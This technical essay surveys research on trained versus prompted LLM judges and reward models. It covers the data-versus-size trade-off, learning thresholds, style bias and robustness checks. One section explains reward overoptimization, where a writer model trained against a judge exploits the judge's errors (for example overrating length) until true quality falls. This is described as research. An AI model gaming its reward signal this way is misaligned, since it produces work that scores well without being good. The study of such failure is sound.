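A team can improve a trained judge by buying more human judgments or by starting from a larger model. It pays for the judgments once, but it pays for the extra parameters every time the judge runs. The judge can therefore be large if it will score only 5,000 texts in total, but it should be small if it will score millions a week, even if that means paying for more judgments. The right mix also depends on how much accuracy each option adds, which researchers have measured several times since 2020.

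### What a doubling buys

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid people to compare short summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of these comparisons. Doubling the data raised a reward model's accuracy on new pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the parameters raised it by about 1.8.

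At those rates, a judge half the size needs about three times as many comparisons to perform as well. The eightfold increase in data added about 3.3 points, as much as making the model three and a half times larger. A judge one-tenth the size would need over 40 times the data, far more than anyone tested. In 2020, then, extra data could make up for a moderate difference in size but not a tenfold one.

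The figure for doubling model size has held up fairly well. Stiennon and colleagues tested their judges on summaries of news articles, which the judges had not seen in training. The 1.3-billion-parameter judge agreed with people 62.4% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter judge 66.5%, a gain of 1.7 points per doubling. The larger judge almost matched the 66.9% agreement between two people. In Skywork-Reward-V2, five years later, going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters within the Qwen3 family added 5.3 points on human votes, or 1.4 per doubling.

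Each doubling of the data costs more than the last. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons takes 1,000 new labels, while going from 8,000 to 16,000 takes 8,000, or $5,600 at 70 cents each. A gain of 1.1 points is also hard to detect. If only one of the two judges, old or new, is correct on 10% of pairs, reducing the margin of error to 1.1 points takes about 3,200 test pairs. A team with a few thousand labels in total can't tell whether its last doubling was worth the money.

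The same study, OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, is better known for its results on models that write summaries. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a 12-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43%.

This looks like a far better exchange rate than the one for judges, but it measures something else. One model learned from feedback and the other from imitation, which teaches a model to copy bad summaries along with good ones. The feedback model was also trained with a judge that had learned from tens of thousands of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality summaries for the larger model to imitate, so nobody knows how much of the gap that would have closed. Summary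 length also accounts for some of feedback's advantage over imitation, about a third of it at 6.7 billion parameters.

Among the text-generating models trained on feedback, larger ones still did better, with the 6.7-billion-parameter version clearly beating the 1.3-billion-parameter one. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), an open reproduction with a different model family, also found gains that grew with size.

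### The 2,000-comparison threshold

The smallest dataset in the 2020 experiment had 8,000 comparisons, close to the upper limit of what counts as modest here. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied smaller datasets in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels for every combination of data and model size would have been very expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions. They trained judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these pairs and held back the rest for testing.

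Judges of every size had a loss close to that of guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that point, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger judges didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to start improving, but the researchers note that this may be a quirk of their setup, since some of OpenAI's other internal results contradicted it.

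Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that judges trained on 2,000 comparisons were limited by the amount of data, not by the number of training steps. Going through the same data four times instead of once made no difference to the results, but training on four times as much new data helped substantially.

Several projects have succeeded with far fewer human labels than the threshold, probably because of the task and the starting model. The gold model's labels had no noise, so human labels should, if anything, have made the threshold higher. If the threshold applied to every judge, a few hundred labels would be nearly worthless for training, and much of the case for modest data would be wrong.

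### Overoptimization

A judge can do well on a test set and still fail when a developer uses it to improve a writer. The developer might have the writer produce many answers and keep the one with the highest score, or use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods favor answers the judge scores highly, including those it overrates. Such errors seldom decide the winner among four candidates, but the winner among 10,000 is quite likely to be an answer the judge has badly overrated.

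True quality therefore rises at first, then levels off and eventually falls, while the judge's scores keep going up. Researchers call this overoptimization, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. Stiennon and colleagues saw it with human evaluators. Training a writer lightly against an early version of their judge improved its summaries, but further training made them worse, until the judge's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

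Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a formula for the gain in true quality when a judge picks the best of n answers:

R = d(α − βd), with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d² is the KL divergence, which measures how far the selection has moved the writer from its original behaviour. The constant α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how fast the judge's mistakes reduce the gain. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β).

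Suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.15. The gain peaks at 0.6 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 22,000 answers, almost 150 times as many, raises d to 3 but reduces the gain to 0.45. If a better judge halved β, the peak gain would double to 1.2 and occur when d is 4. For reinforcement learning, the formula is R = d(α − β ln d), with different values for the constants.

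Random noise in the scores can't explain the decline by itself. If true quality and the judge's errors were independent and both followed bell curves, choosing answers with higher scores would always improve quality, though by less than the scores rose. The researchers mainly blame answers unlike any in the judge's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the judge may keep giving higher scores to longer answers far past the length readers want. The 2020 summary judge had this fault. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter judge preferred the edited version only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people.

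More data raised the writer's peak quality and reduced the decline after it, at least for the 12-million-parameter judge that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used for this test. Larger judges were also harder to exploit. The writer's size mattered little. A 6-billion-parameter writer gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising the writer for moving away from its starting point didn't raise the quality it reached at a given divergence, and acted much like stopping training early.

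A team with few labels should therefore save some to compare the writer's new answers with its old ones at several stages, and stop training when people no longer prefer the new ones. It can also label in several rounds, each time using answers from the current writer. Under the researchers' formula, splitting the same total distance into k rounds adds βd ln k to the gain in reinforcement learning, if the constants stay the same each round. They didn't test this, and with a small budget each round's judge would have fewer new labels to learn from.

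### The square-root-of-logarithm law

The 2022 formulas describe what happens as a developer pushes harder on a given judge, but they don't say how much better the best result gets with more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed an answer in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

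√(min(ln M, K))

If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of 100 random answers will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Drawing a hundred times as many answers therefore increases the best answer's distance above the mean by only about half. That distance grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers.

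M comparisons of two answers each can provide information about at most 2M answers. Even someone who knew the exact quality of all of them could only pick the best of those that suit the next request. If p is the chance that a given answer suits it, and σ is the standard deviation of quality, the average gain can't exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). For a separate reason, it also can't exceed σ√(2K). Aouad and colleagues prove that a suitable choice of comparisons achieves a gain within a constant factor of the lower of these two limits, even when the labels are noisy.

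This theory assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so a label on one answer gives no information about a new one. Real judges are useful because they generalise to new answers. The theory therefore gives a reason to try this curve, but only experiments can show whether it describes trained models.

The researchers tested it with Qwen3 judges of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 requests from Chatbot Arena and used a 4-billion-parameter model to write 600 answers to each, which they grouped into 300 pairs. The preferences came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, not from people. On 128 new requests, they selected the answer each judge ranked highest among up to 8,192 candidates, and found the number of candidates that gave the highest average quality for that judge.

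With the 0.6-billion-parameter judge, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation across ten training sizes, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A straight line explained 57.1%, and a curve based on the square root of M explained 80.3%. The plain logarithm of M explained 99.0%, which is too close to the predicted curve to tell the two apart for this judge. For the two larger judges, the predicted curve fit significantly better than the logarithm. The same general shape appeared when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

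Both curves have much the same practical consequence. The table shows, for each curve, how much of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would come from smaller datasets.

| Comparisons | Requests they cover | Square root of logarithm | Plain logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 7 | 22% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 33 | 49% | 45% |
| 30,000 | 100 | 67% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 333 | 85% | 82% |
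| 300,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

About 10,000 of the 300,000 comparisons thus give half of the improvement. For the square-root curve, the share is (√ln 10,000 − √ln 600) / (√ln 300,000 − √ln 600), or (3.03 − 2.53) / (3.55 − 2.53), which is 0.49. The percentages exclude any gain from the first 600 comparisons, so the share of the total gain over an untrained judge could be higher.

The second column of the table makes these results hard to apply directly. With 300 pairs per request, the judge trained on 10,000 comparisons had seen only 33 requests. A team collecting human preferences would normally spread that many labels over thousands of requests, which would probably prepare the judge better for new ones. Because adding labels here also added requests, the curve combines the benefits of both, and the added requests may account for the larger part.

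The results also assume that the developer knows the best number of candidates for each judge. Aouad and colleagues found this number using the 70-billion-parameter model's scores. A real team would have to find it with human labels, and would sometimes choose badly. The researchers leave testing with human preferences to future work.

Even so, the law suggests that the allowed divergence should rise with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. The divergence from picking the best of n answers is close to ln n − 1, so the number of candidates worth generating should grow at a rate somewhere between the square root of M and M. A judge trained on 100 times more data could then usefully choose among 10 to 100 times more candidates. This range follows from the theory's upper and lower limits, but the researchers didn't test it as a rule.

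### When more data doesn't help

All of these experiments trained and tested a judge on the same kind of preference. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead used a very large training dataset from a different source. It trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million preference pairs, collected from votes on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and measured their loss on three kinds of test during training.

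The first kind contained answers with deliberate flaws, such as an inserted factual error or a well-written reply to the wrong question. Judges of all three sizes kept getting better at spotting these with more data. On the six tests with a correct answer, such as mathematics, code and factual questions, improvement depended on size. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge didn't improve on any of them. The 7-billion one improved slightly on two but got worse on some of the harder ones, while the 72-billion one improved on all six.

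Tests of subjective preference showed no such trend. Their labels came from visitors to Chatbot Arena, trained annotators and GPT-4. With all three sources, the loss soon stopped falling and sometimes rose, whatever the size of the judge. The 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter judges were about equal, but the 1.5-billion-parameter judge was clearly different from both.

Wang and colleagues suspect that some of these tests reward style. Early in training, their judge picked the voters' favourite in 82% of pairs where the favourite was the longer answer, but in only 57% where it was the shorter one. More training raised the 57% and left the 82% roughly unchanged, so the judge came to rely less on length. If a test is based on the preferences of people or models that favour long, heavily formatted answers, a judge that comes to rely less on length will appear to stagnate on it.

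To check, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts the preferred answer from the judge's scores and four style features (length, lists, headings and bold text). This adjusts every judge's results for the style preferences in the test's labels, so the remaining differences between judges should reflect content. After the adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter judge still did slightly worse than the 7-billion one on GPT-4's labels, but it did better on the human-labelled tests, where style had hidden the benefit of its size.

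The adjustment doesn't explain why more data failed to help, because it barely changed the results on the trained annotators' labels, and the loss on that test didn't fall with more data either. Wang and colleagues call this an open question. A simpler possibility is that people who vote on programming answers want different things from people who chat with a chatbot, so further votes from the first group eventually reveal little about the second. This would fit the finding in Skywork-Reward-V2 that the best predictor of Chatbot Arena votes was a judge trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

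Calling style a distortion also assumes that readers are wrong to care about it. A team may well want its judge to ignore padding. But if it aims to match a particular group of people who like bullet points, a judge that ignores bullet points is less accurate. Adjusting for style shows why the judge and the raters disagree, but the team still has to decide which of them to follow.

The researchers then fine-tuned the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models on ordinary preference datasets, either directly or after training on the forum data. This is the closest the study comes to directly comparing a modest dataset with a large one. The table shows style-adjusted accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes and on factual questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

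| Training data | Human votes, 7B | Human votes, 72B | Factual questions, 7B | Factual questions, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 63.3% | 64.8% | 63.6% | 70.2% |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 63.2% | 65.1% | 65.6% | 72.4% |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 66.2% | 68.1% | 68.0% | 79.0% |
| Forum votes, then HelpSteer2 | 64.9% | 66.7% | 66.5% | 75.0% |

When tested on human votes, the small model did as well with 7,000 pairs labelled by trained annotators as with 100,000 pairs labelled by a language model. Adding another three points took 800,000 pairs. Making the model ten times larger added only 1.5 points, and starting from the forum votes added 1.6, so the small model with forum votes matched the large one without them. The forum votes cost nothing to label, but training on 15 million of them takes a lot of computing.

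On factual questions, by contrast, the larger model scored 6.7 points higher with the same 7,000 pairs, and the forum votes closed less than half of that gap. The datasets differ in content and labelling as well as size, so comparing the rows doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. But the contrast between the two kinds of question is large, and it makes sense, because preference data can teach a judge what people like but can't easily teach an 8-billion-parameter model the chemistry it needs to tell whether an answer is right.

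### Why a few hundred labels are sometimes enough

In its ad-safety study, Google trained useful judges with 250 to 450 expert labels, whereas the judges of 2022 began to learn at 2,000 comparisons. The two results are compatible because they differ in at least three ways. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so we can only infer how much each contributes.

The most obvious difference is that Google's judges learned one policy, such as what counts as clickbait, while the judges of 2022 had to rank answers to almost any instruction. A few hundred comparisons can cover only a few of the qualities that matter across poems, summaries and code. A narrow standard should take fewer examples to learn, and it seems to take fewer parameters too.

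Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, trained LLM judges to rate an online shop's chatbot for bias, toxicity and personalisation. They left each model frozen and trained only 32 vectors, which the model processes as if they were extra words at the start of the prompt. For Qwen 3.5 0.8B, this raised Krippendorff's alpha from −0.76 to 0.75 on bias and from −0.75 to 0.74 on toxicity. Some of this gain came from correcting how the model used the scale, since without training it gave nearly every response a 1 or a 2.

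Size mattered more when the same judges were tested on ToxiGen, which contains isolated statements instead of shop conversations. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen judge reached an alpha of 0.62 and the 8-billion Llama judge 0.41, while the two judges of about a billion parameters reached only modest agreement. A small model may therefore be enough for a narrow standard as long as the type of text stays the same. The judges were trained on 9,615 chatbot responses, each rated by three people, so the study supports using small models for narrow tasks but doesn't show that a few hundred labels are enough to train them.

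Newer base models probably also lower the threshold. The judges of 2022 started from GPT-3 models, some with only a few million parameters, while a current small model may already represent much of what makes an answer good. The 2026 experiment by Aouad and colleagues is a useful comparison because it also used a reward model's labels and a broad range of requests. Judging by their spacing, about three of its ten training sizes must have been at or below 2,000 comparisons. The smallest judge's results still lay close to a smooth curve from 600 comparisons upwards, which would not have happened if they had stayed flat for a long stretch below 2,000.

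Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, used even smaller samples of human preferences. They trained a small network on between 100 and 50,000 pairs to score answers from the hidden states of a frozen Llama 3.1 8B, and had it choose the best of 16 answers. The quality of its choices, measured by a Skywork reward model rather than by people, rose with more data throughout that range. With 1,000 pairs, the small network did almost as well on one dataset as training all 8 billion parameters, and slightly better on another. *GFRIEND* (2025) reports that about 3,000 pairs from an 80,000-pair collection were sometimes enough to match judges trained on full datasets, again on general requests.

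The third difference is the choice of items. Google collected labels for ads near the boundary, whereas the 2022 comparisons used random pairs of answers from the same writer. Google also changed the labellers, and the evidence on choosing preference pairs by difficulty is mixed, so a team shouldn't count on selection to greatly reduce the number of judgments it needs.

A label can also carry more information than which answer won. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a way to train reward models on how strongly people prefer one answer, using agreement between raters as a sign of strength. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, this method matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. That saving is useful but small compared with the gap between 300 labels and 2,000.

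Written comments give a model more information than preference labels, which only record which of two summaries was better. A comment such as "this leaves out why she quit" identifies what to change. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a model revised its summaries in line with people's comments and then learned from the revisions. After training with 100 comments, it wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained on the unrevised summaries. Each figure has a margin of five points, so the difference could be luck.

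A team can test whether its own task needs more labels or a larger model. It can train the same judge on 250, 500 and 1,000 randomly chosen labels, repeat each size with several different samples, and test every judge on the same held-out pairs. Then it can repeat the 1,000-label run with a model twice as large. If accuracy is still near chance at 1,000 labels, the task is probably too broad for the budget or the base model too weak. If accuracy rises by three points with each doubling of the labels but hardly changes with the larger model, the team should buy more labels next.

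## Small trained judges against large prompted ones

A team can train a small judge on a few thousand human judgments, or it can skip the labelling and send every text to a large model with a good prompt. In several studies that compare the two directly, the small judge often does better on the task it was trained for, but the size of its lead depends heavily on how much effort the researchers put into the large model's prompt and how closely the test resembled the training data.

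### A 1.7-billion-parameter judge against GPT-5

Wang and Lee (2026), in *More Human, More Efficient*, had seven small models answer 97 human-written questions about the Singapore Prison Service's website. Experts scored the 679 answers from −2 to 2 on six criteria, including accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Each answer received two sets of scores, for a modest dataset of about 8,100 individual scores.

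They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on these scores, using LoRA and 4-bit storage. To reduce overfitting, they made altered copies of the examples by rewording the instructions, changing the order of the question, context and answer, and hiding some inessential words. They then used held-out answers to compare the judge with OpenAI models, all of which newer models have since surpassed. They repeated the experiment on GoEmotions, a public set of short texts labelled by emotion.

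| Judge | Krippendorff's alpha, prison-service answers | Macro-F1, emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained with altered copies | 0.577 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained without them | 0.430 | 49.7 |
| The same, stopped early | 0.438 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5-mini, plain prompt | 0.246 | 38.8 |
| GPT-5.2, plain prompt | 0.205 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.196 | 37.3 |
| GPT-5.2, optimized prompt | 0.047 | 39.3 |
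| GPT-4o, optimized prompt | 0.010 | 23.1 |

The lead over GPT-5-mini in the first column is 0.33, as the paper's results section states, although the abstract gives 0.23. There are good reasons to think both figures are too high, though either would be a large win for a model that runs on a single consumer graphics card.

The most serious problem is that Wang and Lee split the data into 90% for training and 10% for testing after making the altered copies, and they don't mention keeping all the versions of an answer together. If they didn't, nearly every test item had another version in the training data, and the judge could do well by remembering the scores. With three versions of each answer, for example, a random split would put at least one other version of a test item in the training data 99% of the time.

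The results without altered copies, 0.43 and 0.44, are probably closer to the truth. Even these may be too high, because the seven answers to a question, or the two sets of scores for one answer, could have been on both sides of the split. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, found that nearly all the judges they trained were less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions from the training data. Splitting by question before making any copies would have avoided both problems.

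The prompted models also had a harder task than necessary. The rubric gives "clear" answers a 1 and "extremely clear" ones a 2, and only examples can show where these experts divided the two. The paper's sample prompt names the six criteria but doesn't define them. If the GPT models received the same prompt, they had to guess what each number meant. Alpha also penalises scores that are consistently too high or too low, so fitting one or two weights to GPT-5-mini's scores might have closed much of the gap.

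The strong baseline was supposed to be prompts optimized by MIPROv2, a program that uses labelled data to search for the best instructions and worked examples. But GPT-4o's alpha fell from 0.196 with the plain prompt to 0.010 with the optimized one, which is about chance. The search could have kept the plain prompt, so it should rarely finish far below it. A fault in the set-up seems more likely than a real limit of prompting.

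Wang and Lee don't report how well the experts agreed with each other, so an alpha of 0.577 could be close to human agreement or far below it. They also couldn't get usable scores from Qwen3-1.7B without successful training, so the experiment doesn't compare training with prompting on the same small model. They trained each version only once, reasoning that a fine-tuned model is deterministic, but a different split or training run could have given a different result.

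Still, 0.43 is well above 0.25, and the emotion results show the same pattern. For a task this narrow, I would train a small model on a few thousand expert scores rather than use a plain GPT-5 prompt, though the experiment doesn't show whether the small model would beat a large one that was also given some of those scores.

### Taste in creative writing

Prison-service answers can be checked against a web page, but stories and poems can't. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese ones, from poems and scripts to speeches and advertisements. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and trained annotators scored them from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least a point. They then tested seven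 existing reward models and 14 language models that had only a prompt. These are some of the results:

| Judge | English | Chinese | Lowest and highest English genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, from Qwen2.5 7B | 81.8% | 73.3% | 65.5% to 92.0% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 62.6% | 55.6% | 44.8% to 78.3% |
| RM-R1, from DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | 62.5% | 62.6% | 52.2% to 71.3% |
| RM-R1, from DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | 56.8% | 50.3% | 37.9% to 64.8% |
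| Skywork 8B, an early version | 53.1% | 52.0% | 41.4% to 65.2% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro, prompted | 68.7% | 62.5% | 56.5% to 74.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 65.7% | 62.7% | 34.8% to 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4, prompted | 61.0% | 56.0% | 43.5% to 65.7% |
| OpenAI o3, prompted | 48.1% | 42.0% | 21.7% to 72.0% |

The best trained judge has 7 billion parameters and beat the best prompted one by 13 points in English, a gap far too large to be luck with 1,200 pairs. But the other six reward models scored between 47% and 63%, all below Doubao-1.5-Pro, a large ByteDance model. A team that picked one of the seven without testing it would probably have done better by prompting a large model.

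The researchers credit reasoning for the winner's success, since RM-R1 models write out their reasons before choosing. But the other two RM-R1 models also do this, and they scored 25 and 19 points lower. Reasoning didn't consistently help the prompted models either. The weaker 7-billion-parameter version may have had trouble giving a readable verdict. *J4R* (2025) reports systematic output-format problems in what appears to be the same model.

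Length is another possible explanation. The researchers describe the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so a minority of very long texts accounts for much of the difference. A judge that always picked the longer text might score well above 50%, but the paper reports no result for this. The results also probably contain a copying error, because two reward models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres.

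None of the reward models had been trained on these annotators' judgments. The benchmark therefore shows that a small trained judge can beat much larger prompted ones on taste, but it doesn't show that a modest dataset is enough to train one.

The genre results are noisy, since English poetry and scripts have only 20 to 40 pairs each. However, 13 of the 14 prompted models scored below 50% on English scripts, which is hard to attribute to noise. The models seem to share a preference in scripts that differs from the annotators'.

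### Agreement among models and agreement with people

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of shared taste in Indian languages. In one of their two datasets, three people each scored 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life in eight languages. Five large models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, scored the same answers. The table shows the average correlation between two raters of each kind.

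| Criterion | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Natural, grammatical language | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Unsupported claims | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

On language quality, the models agreed with each other as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% as much. Looking only at agreement among the models could therefore make them seem as reliable as human raters. On task requirements, which are easier to verify, the models came much closer to people.

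Correlating the models with the average of all three people, which is less noisy, raises the 0.418 to 0.519. That figure can't fairly be compared with the 0.474 between two people, so the researchers also held out one person at a time and compared both that person and the models with the average of the other two.

By this measure, combining two models was enough to beat a held-out person on task requirements. On language quality, one model's scores correlated at about 0.25 with the two-person average, compared with 0.43 for the held-out person's. Averaging all five models raised the correlation to 0.38, and the researchers extrapolate that an unlimited number of models would reach only about 0.40. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the models share. Many studies of small judges use a large model's verdicts in place of human labels, so they can't detect these errors.

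The same study also tested whether human labels could correct the problem. The researchers adapted three models to judge health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. These models had 24 to 32 billion parameters, more than the small models considered here. The researchers used 5,683 human scores for fine-tuning and 2,935 preference pairs for DPO. They also tried putting up to three scored examples in the prompt instead of training the models. The table shows the correlation with human scores for the best version of each method.

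| Method | Sarvam-M 24B | Gemma 3 27B | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.106 | 0.124 | 0.011 |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.019 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.127 | 0.164 | 0.098 |
| DPO | 0.094 | 0.115 | 0.072 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 0.136 | 0.155 | 0.107 |

For two of the three models, a few examples in the prompt did at least as well as training on thousands of labels. Only Aya clearly gained more from training. The most elaborate method, which added examples to the prompt of a trained Sarvam-M, scored about 0.184, practically the same as examples alone, but it improved all four criteria, whereas examples alone left completeness unchanged. Sarvam-M with examples beat GPT-5.5, which scored 0.123 with a plain prompt.

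Training mostly changed how the judges used the scale. Their scores varied about a third as much as the human scores before fine-tuning, and slightly more than the human scores afterwards. But the judges' ordering of the answers moved very little towards the human ordering. Fine-tuning even lowered the correlation between their completeness scores and the human ones, from 0.134 to 0.079.

All these correlations are low, and it isn't clear how much of that is due to the judges. The health dataset merges the ratings of 15 people without recording who gave which score, so nobody can calculate how well they agreed. The researchers compared the judges' 0.184 with human agreement of 0.474, but the human figure comes from the other dataset. They also picked the best version of each method by its score on the test items, which favours methods with more versions.

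### Trained judges on unfamiliar tasks

Even a judge that has learned one group's standard may fail when the format changes. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four early trained judges on each other's test sets and compared them with a late-2023 version of GPT-4. JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J can compare two answers. Prometheus learned to score one answer at a time, so for the comparisons below the researchers had it score both and took the higher-scoring answer as its choice.

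| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test (correlation) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 | 48.7% |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 | 55.2% |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 | 51.7% |
| Prometheus 13B | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.86 | 53.2% |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 | 66.9% |

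Prometheus was the only judge to beat GPT-4 on its own test by this measure, but GPT-4, not people, had labeled that test. On the two tests with human labels, PandaLM's and Auto-J's, GPT-4 came first. So these results don't show that the trained judges matched people better than a large prompted model, even on their own tests.

The trained judges' performance suffered less when the pairs came from a different source than when the format changed. Auto-J outperformed PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. But JudgeLM and PandaLM were poor at scoring single answers, and Prometheus was only 24.6% accurate on JudgeLM's test when it had to choose directly between two answers. All four judges were well behind GPT-4 on MT-Bench because they had trained only on single exchanges, while MT-Bench conversations include a second question.

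The trained judges did worst on LLMBar, where an incorrect answer often looks better than the correct one. On its four misleading sets, they picked the correct answer between 17% and 47% of the time, compared with between 64% and 77% for GPT-4. Scores that far below 50% suggest the judges had learned to prefer polished answers.

Huang and colleagues argue that training had turned small judges into narrow classifiers. To test this, they trained DeBERTa, a text classifier about one-twentieth the size of a 7-billion-parameter model, on the same data as JudgeLM. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, close to JudgeLM's own 82.4%. On Prometheus's data, the scores of three differently built judges correlated at 0.95 or higher with each other but at only about 0.63 with GPT-4's. The training data influenced the verdicts more than the choice of model did.

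If a team only needs a model for a narrow task, one far smaller than 7 billion parameters may be enough, but a narrow classifier won't follow new instructions. Adding worked examples to JudgeLM's prompt lowered its accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68% to 41%. GPT-4 also lost 11 points when given examples, so the examples themselves may have caused some of JudgeLM's drop.

Huang and colleagues suggest using the small judge where it is confident and sending the rest to GPT-4. When they sent half of the items to GPT-4, average accuracy over four tests rose from 69.7% with JudgeLM alone to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% that GPT-4 achieved alone at twice the cost.

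### General-purpose small judges

The judges in that study each learned from one kind of data in one format. Developers have since tried to fix this by training judges on many tasks at once. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes a Llama 3.1 8B judge trained on 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets, covering pairwise comparisons, scores and yes-or-no checks. On 11 benchmarks outside its training data, it averaged 0.756, compared with 0.743 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.660 for the same Llama model before this training. Rewording the prompt in several ways hardly affected its accuracy on RewardBench. It agreed with medical experts on 74% of items, up from 64% before this training.

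These results answer part of the objection, because the judge could still follow different prompts. But its performance dropped on harder material. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, tested that judge alongside FARE-8B, their own judge, trained on 2.5 million examples. On JudgeBench and When2Call (a test of when a model should use outside tools), a judge gets credit only if it is right in both orders of the responses, so guessing scores 25%.

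| Judge | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | When2Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atla Selene 8B | 21.1% | 71.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 52.3% | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| FARE-8B | 55.7% | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 84.9% | 93.8% | 75.8% |

On JudgeBench, FARE-8B scored only three points higher than a prompted model of the same size and 29 points lower than GPT-5. It beat GPT-5 only on tool use, for which Xu and colleagues had added training examples made by inserting errors into correct tool calls. Again, training helped most with a specific kind of judgment, while judging correctness in general depended more on the underlying model.

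A judge's training method also affects how well it handles new formats. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared two judges of images and text. The judge trained to imitate examples did badly at comparing pairs, a format it hadn't seen, while the one trained with reinforcement learning to reason did much better.

Small models have become better judges without special training. In *SLMJury* (2026), Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, matched the reference verdicts on 88.2% of items across eight benchmarks, just behind the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 at 89.6%. Results varied widely by task, with Qwen2.5 models scoring over 90% on mathematics but under 65% on general reasoning. *JudgePanel* (2026) found that specialised judges, including some with 70 billion parameters, didn't consistently beat general models, and that most of them were sensitive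 to the order of the answers.

A public general-purpose judge is a reasonable starting point, but it may not beat a newer ordinary model of the same size. The case for training is strongest when a team has its own standard and labels.

### Checks before trusting a trained judge

A high score on a random test set shows that a judge works on similar data. The checks below test for the failures described above. The team should run them on the large prompted judge too, because it may fail in the same ways.

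The first is to test on answers from a later date or another source. Singh and colleagues trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. All nine combinations of model and training method lost accuracy on mathematics problems. Retraining on the newer answers always helped, by as much as 7.6 points, and the retrained judges still handled the older answers almost as well. A team can run a similar test by training only on texts from before a certain date and testing on later ones. If accuracy drops, it can label some recent texts and continue training the existing judge, which worked about as well as starting again for two of the three models in the study.

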